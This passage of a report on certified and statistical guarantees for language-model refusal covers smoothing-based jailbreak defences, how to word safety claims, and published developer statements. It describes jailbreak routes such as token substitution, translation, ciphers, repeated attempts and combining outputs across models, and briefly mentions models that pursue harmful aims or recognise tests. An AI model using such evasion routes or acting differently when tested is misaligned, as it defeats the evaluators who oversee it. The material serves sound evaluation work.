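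share flagged after the change ≥ share flagged before − (1 − 0.9^d)

If the detector flags 95% of copies of the original prompt, it must still flag at least 54% after any five substitutions. After six, the guaranteed minimum falls to 48%. A system that declines whenever the detector flags more than half of the copies is therefore certified to decline this prompt after up to five substitutions. Detection is hard because the detector has to recognise a harmful request from about a tenth of its tokens.

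Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, calculate the worst case more exactly for several kinds of random change. When they used GPT-4o as a detector and replaced tokens at random instead of hiding them, the certificate covered an average of 2.02 substitutions anywhere in a harmful prompt. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 when the attacker could change only a region at the end of the prompt.

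Researchers have also applied smoothing to the model that writes the answers. SmoothLLM, an early method, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. Its guarantee depends on the assumption that an attack always fails once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the attack then usually fails. The developer has to use known attacks to estimate how often this happens, and the estimate may not apply to a new attack.

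*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) hides random content tokens but always keeps the tokens that give the prompt its structure, because the model can break down without them. By the calculation above, there would be no protection against changes to the tokens that are always kept. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) develops a general theory for defences of this type and presents one such defence that works on models whose weights are secret.

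All these certificates cover small edits. A certificate for two substitutions or twenty added tokens does not apply to a prompt that has been translated or written in cipher.

### Proofs about very small models

For a small enough model, a developer can prove facts about every input without adding a filter or a guide. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. If there are 64 possible numbers, K = 4 gives about 17 million inputs, and running the model on all of them would itself be a proof. K = 20 gives more than 10³⁶ inputs, which is too many to run, so a proof would need a shortcut.

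Gross and colleagues found shortcuts by working out how the weights perform the task. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each giving a lower limit on accuracy, and checked that the strategies carried over to 151 models trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter limits.

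The main obstacle was that models also contain small errors with no apparent pattern. A short proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and these allowances compound. A large language model has far more weights in which such errors can build up. "Harmful" is also much harder to define than "the largest number". The proved accuracy is an average over all inputs, so a guarantee of at least 99% would still allow the model to fail on one input in a hundred.

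### Prompts covered, property proved and cost

| Method | Prompts covered | What the proof establishes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | All | The system never gives an answer outside the list | No new answers |
| VALID, from Emde and colleagues | All | A limit on the probability of each exact answer | A trained guide, and rejected good answers |
| Consensus sampling, from Kalai and colleagues | All | A failure rate at most R times the average of the safest models on that prompt | Several models, and frequent abstention |
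| Erase-and-check, from Kumar and colleagues | Harmful prompts with up to d added tokens | Detection at least as good as the filter's on the original prompts | Many runs of the filter, and some false alarms |
| Smoothed detector, from Chen and colleagues | Harmful prompts with a few tokens substituted | The detector still flags the prompt | Many runs on damaged copies |
| Compact proofs, from Gross and colleagues | All inputs to a very small model | A lower limit on average accuracy | A detailed analysis of the weights |

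None of these methods proves that a general-purpose assistant will refuse a harmful request however it is worded. The approved list comes closest, but a system that uses it is no longer a general-purpose assistant. VALID suits a product whose permitted answers look quite different from the forbidden ones, such as a chatbot that answers questions about train times.

The methods can be combined, but each one's guarantee still depends on its own conditions. A medical chatbot could use erase-and-check on its prompts and VALID on its answers. If someone asked in Swahili for help with tax fraud, the erase-and-check certificate would apply only if the filter flagged the original request. VALID's limits would hold in any language, but the developer would know how low they were only for the off-topic answers in the sample, which might all be in English.

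## How should a guarantee be stated so that it claims no more than was shown?

Suppose the developer of that medical chatbot advertises it as "certified safe". A patient would reasonably take this to mean that it answers any question safely in any language, although the certificates cover only some added tokens and a sample of off-topic answers. The proofs are sound, but the advertisement omits their conditions, and the patient has no way to infer them.

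### What a complete statement names

A complete statement about a model's answers names ten things:

- The model version and sampling settings, because either can change the output distribution. Anthropic published its test results for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Ten weeks later it released a successor, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which needs results of its own.
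- The system around the model, including its system prompt and filters. As Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce false alarms. A test of the product before this change may not describe the product after it.
- The forbidden event and how graders judged it, because partial help counts as a failure in some tests and not in others. For automated graders, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a check against human judgements on a representative sample.
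- How the developer drew the prompts, because the usual limits need a random draw of prompts that played no part in training. A US government programme, described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, keeps its test data away from developers for this reason.
- The number of independent prompts, which can be far smaller than the number of prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues made 216,486 from 200 requests. If a model answered all of them safely, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.0014%, but counting only the 200 requests gives 1.5%.
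- Whether the promise is about an average or about each prompt, since a low average allows some prompts to fail every time.
- The confidence level, and whether it applies to one limit or to several at once.
- The assumption that links the test to use, for example that people will send the same mix of requests. Readers who know the product may be able to tell that the assumption is wrong.
- What the developer did not test. If a report doesn't mention Zulu, readers can't tell whether the model did well in Zulu or nobody tried it.
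- What would void the statement, such as further tuning, so that nobody keeps quoting it after it has stopped being true.

Even a result with no observed violations needs careful wording. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports no violations in 500 trials for two of its models, but adds that the true violation rate could be about 0.6% and that these results are not "certified zeros". It also states that the full proof applies to a version of the method that splits its data. The default version has an extra error term, which averaged less than 1% but reached about 34% in the worst case.

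### Three claims rewritten

"The model refuses harmful requests" has no number, no source of prompts and no exceptions. For the test with 3,000 clean answers, a developer could write this instead:

> We drew 3,000 harmful requests at random from a collection of English requests that we had not used to train or choose the model. Version 2.1 answered each one once, at temperature 1, with its standard system prompt and no filters. Two people read every answer and found none harmful. With 95% confidence, the average failure rate on requests from this collection is at most 0.1%. Some individual requests may fail much more often. The limit applies to real use only if people send a similar mix of requests. We did not test other languages, ciphers or longer conversations. This result no longer applies if the weights, settings or system prompt change.

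The new version drops the word "refuses", because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. It is too long for a headline, but a shorter version can still be accurate: "We are 95% confident that, on average, the model gives harmful answers to at most one in 1,000 English requests like those we tested."

The claim "Our tuning provably yields the optimal safe distribution" overstates the theorem, which identifies the output distribution that would maximize the training objective but doesn't prove that training reached it. The developer can estimate the shortfall, because the best possible score minus the model's score equals β times the average KL divergence of the model from the optimum.

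The word "safe" isn't justified either. In the earlier example with a reward of 1 for refusing and β = 0.25, the optimum itself gives harmful answers 0.46% of the time. If every training prompt were like the plain-English request in that example, and the tuned model always refused, an accurate statement would be:

> For this reward, reference model and β, exactly one output distribution on each training prompt maximizes our objective. The best possible average score on the training prompts is 0.9454, and our model scored 0.9442. The best-scoring distribution would still give harmful answers to 0.46% of these prompts. We have not proved anything about other prompts or about whether the reward is the right one.

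This model is safer on the training prompts than the optimum, so the original claim was wrong about both optimality and safety.

"Certified against all prompts" is closer to the truth when the system is VALID, whose limits do hold for every prompt. The overclaim is about the answers:

> For every prompt, in any language or encoding, the probability that the system returns a particular answer from our published list of 1,000 off-topic answers is at most 10⁻¹⁰. The probability that it returns any answer on the list is at most 10⁻⁷. We have not calculated limits for other answers.

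This statement needs no confidence level, because the developer calculated the limits instead of estimating them from a sample. Further tuning of the main model would void the result of the 3,000-prompt test but not VALID's limits, which depend only on the guide, the threshold and the number of tries. The developer could replace the main model and keep the certificate, provided the software checks answers against the new model's probabilities.

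### One row for each language and encoding

A report on several languages and encodings should give each its own count and limit. The figures in this example are invented:

| Form of request | Independent requests | Harmful answers | Unusable answers | Upper limit on failure rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| French | 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 0.63% |
| Swahili | 300 | 15 | 90 | 7.6% |
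| English in ROT13 | 300 | 0 | 285 | 1.0% |
| Zulu | 0 | – | – | Not tested |

Pooling the rows gives 17 harmful answers to 4,600 requests, or 0.37%. This rate depends on how many requests the tester collected in each language. It is far below the 5% failure rate in Swahili because the test included ten times as many requests in English. Weighting the four tested forms equally gives 1.3%. Neither figure is much use to a clinic that plans to use the model in Swahili.

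The ROT13 row shows no harmful answers, but the column for unusable answers shows that the model gave a usable reply to only 15 requests. That puts an upper limit of 18% on the failure rate among requests the model can handle, so a more capable successor could have a failure rate far above 1%. For Zulu, the test supports no limit below 100%.

Olmo-3.1-32B had no failures on 200 English requests, which supports an upper limit of 1.5% on its failure rate. When Neuwinger and colleagues translated the requests, its failure rate was about nine times that limit. Reporting the English result in one row and "other languages: not tested" in another would have shown readers that the limit applied only to English requests.

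Each extra row is another chance for a limit to be wrong. To be 95% confident in all four limits at once, the developer can use 98.75% confidence for each, which raises the English limit from 0.1% to 0.15%. Small groups should stay in the table even though their limits are high, so that readers can see, for example, that ten clean answers give a limit of 26%.

A guarantee should also give separate results for each subject area and type of conversation. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, 99.90% of responses to single harmful requests about child safety were harmless, as were 99.30% of those about suicide and self-harm. In longer conversations, the model behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of child-safety tests and 60% of suicide and self-harm tests (the latter with a margin of error of 14 points). The two kinds of test are graded differently, so the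 drop isn't an exact measurement, but nobody could have predicted it from the single-request scores.

### What official guidance asks for

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed questions in a test and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all questions similar to them. An estimate of generalized accuracy needs a wider uncertainty interval because it has to allow for the choice of questions.

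Suppose a model answers each of 200 questions ten times and, as in Miller's example, its chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The 95% margin of error is 1.8 percentage points for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on those 200 questions) and 4.4 points for generalized accuracy (accuracy on similar questions). Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company choosing between two such models would know which did better on the test, but not which would do better on similar questions.

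Keller and colleagues also show how to get narrower intervals from a *generalized linear mixed model*, which treats question difficulty as a random quantity with an assumed distribution. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On one task, their results varied less across repeats of the same question than on the other, but more from question to question, which the average alone does not show.

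The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, though, which are riskier for refusal than for ordinary questions. If a model fails every time on a tiny cluster of prompts, a smooth distribution fitted to the other prompts could miss that cluster. The benchmarks in the study measured knowledge and reasoning, not refusal.

Generalized accuracy still covers only questions like those in the test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a broader standard, *external validity*, which means that test results must be a suitable proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company can demonstrate this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from real use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary.

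This covers two items that developers often omit: how the test relates to actual use, and which conditions nobody tested. But documenting a difference doesn't measure its effect. A company could disclose that it tested only English prompts while its customers write in sixty languages, and readers would still not know how often the model fails in the other fifty-nine.

The International Network, whose ten members include the EU, Japan and the United States, advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, partly because the definition "bounds the scope of the claims that can be made from the results". This is good advice, but the guidance excludes refusal testing and how to interpret results, the two subjects a developer would need help with here. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning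 to emerge.

### Three published statements

Anthropic's statement about Claude Fable 5.1 covers much of the list. It identifies the final version of the model, gives results with and without the consumer site's system prompt, and states that the tests left out the additional safeguards used in production. It names the seven languages, defines a harmless response and describes typical failures. One small gap is that the tested system prompt was "near-final", so it may not match the one customers received.

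The larger gaps are in the numbers, because Anthropic pools results from the seven languages and doesn't give the number of prompts beside them. The margins are ±0.73 points without a system prompt and ±0.08 points on the consumer site. If these were 95% margins for independent answers, they would correspond to about 3,600 answers in the first setting and 28,000 in the second. Without the counts, readers can't tell whether the tests differed in size or the margins allow for related prompts.

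OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6 Astra is much less complete. OpenAI states that on its own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests the model "refuses 91.5% of requests", up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure clearly comes from a particular set of hostile prompts, and the comparison is useful. But the upper limit on the failure rate depends on the number of prompts. It would be 12.5% with 200 independent prompts and 9.6% with 2,000.

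A refusal rate per request also understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. In the system card for the same model, OpenAI addresses this with a test that the model passes only if it resists every attempt within a given budget. The card also gives 95% intervals for tests on fixed jailbreak prompts, half of which came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

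OpenAI's safety overview contains a third statement, that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". The statement compares two models but gives no failure rate for either, and "significantly" could mean that the difference is large or only that it is unlikely to be due to chance. To support the comparison, OpenAI should report both models' results on the same prompts, with an interval for the difference.

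Such comparisons can also favour the newer model because of how the developer chose the prompts. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, but on unrelated ones. If a tester collects prompts on which the old model fails, the old model will fail on all of them and the new one on 10%, although neither is safer overall. OpenAI built its challenging prompts around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and took its fixed jailbreak prompts from attacks on earlier models. It acknowledges that those models can be expected to score lower. Some of the reported improvement could therefore come from how OpenAI selected the prompts, although its other tests also point to a safer model.

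OpenAI added the card's most careful sentence on September 9, six days after publication. In the section on alignment, which concerns whether the model behaves as intended, the company wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Are narrow claims too weak to guide decisions?

Someone deciding whether to release a model might object that a precisely worded guarantee leaves out what they need to know. They can't work out from a 0.1% limit on an average how much harm a failure would do, how many attackers there will be or what those attackers will try. A developer that waits for a proof about every prompt will never release anything, and if it releases a model without one, the narrow claim seems to have made no difference to the decision.

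A guarantee about individual answers may also leave out harm that comes from combining them with other help. In a test described in Anthropic's system card, outside testers asked Claude Fable 5.1 for generic, defensive or educational material without revealing their target. In four of ten sessions, they built a working cyberattack by combining its output with help from a weaker model. No single answer needed to be a clear failure, so a low failure rate per answer wouldn't have ruled this out. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results alone, which would mean that its model added little danger in these cases.

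Some decisions need only a narrow claim. The 5% failure rate in the invented Swahili row is a good reason not to release that model in Swahili, however well it performs in other languages. The large improvement from Anthropic's system prompt is a good reason to include safety instructions in products built on the model. Decision-makers can't check a broad claim such as "the model is safe", even though it seems more useful.

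Narrow results can support a decision through a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. For a chatbot, the top-level claim might be that serious harm is unlikely in the first six months. Supporting claims could be that the model rarely gives harmful answers, that a filter catches most of those it does give, and that staff would notice an attack quickly.

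Failure rates for a model and its filter cannot always be multiplied. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to at most 0.1% of requests and the filter misses 10% of harmful answers. The combined limit is 0.01% only if the 10% holds for this model's harmful answers. If the developer measured it on harmful answers from older models, the filter might miss every one from the new model, and the limit would remain 0.1%. OpenAI combines refusals, automated classifiers and later detection of misuse, so the same condition applies to each layer. The most direct solution is to test the whole system together.

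Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims about the risk that its models pursue harmful aims of their own, including that certain hidden problems are very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. Because the claims are listed separately, a reader who doubts one can see which part of the argument is affected. The report also has sections on monitoring and on limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

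But a safety case can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Many of Anthropic's claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which can't be combined exactly. One claim is that the company has considered the right threats, which no sample of prompts can establish. The argument needs such judgements because tests alone can't cover everything. Similarly, Anthropic calls its automated tests for biological weapons "necessary but not sufficient" and adds the findings of expert testers.

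A developer can at least revise the argument when new evidence arrives. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. Monitoring can also provide evidence about ordinary use, but only after people have started using the model. Monitoring therefore works better for harms that the developer can stop or reverse than for harms that are unacceptable even once.

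A developer can connect the two approaches by deciding in advance which monitoring result would void the original statement. Suppose the developer claims an average failure rate of at most 0.1% and, after release, reviews 10,000 randomly chosen harmful requests. If the claim still held, the chance of finding 16 or more harmful answers would be below 5%. The developer could commit to withdrawing the claim if the review finds that many. The safety case could also name the person who would then decide whether to withdraw the model.
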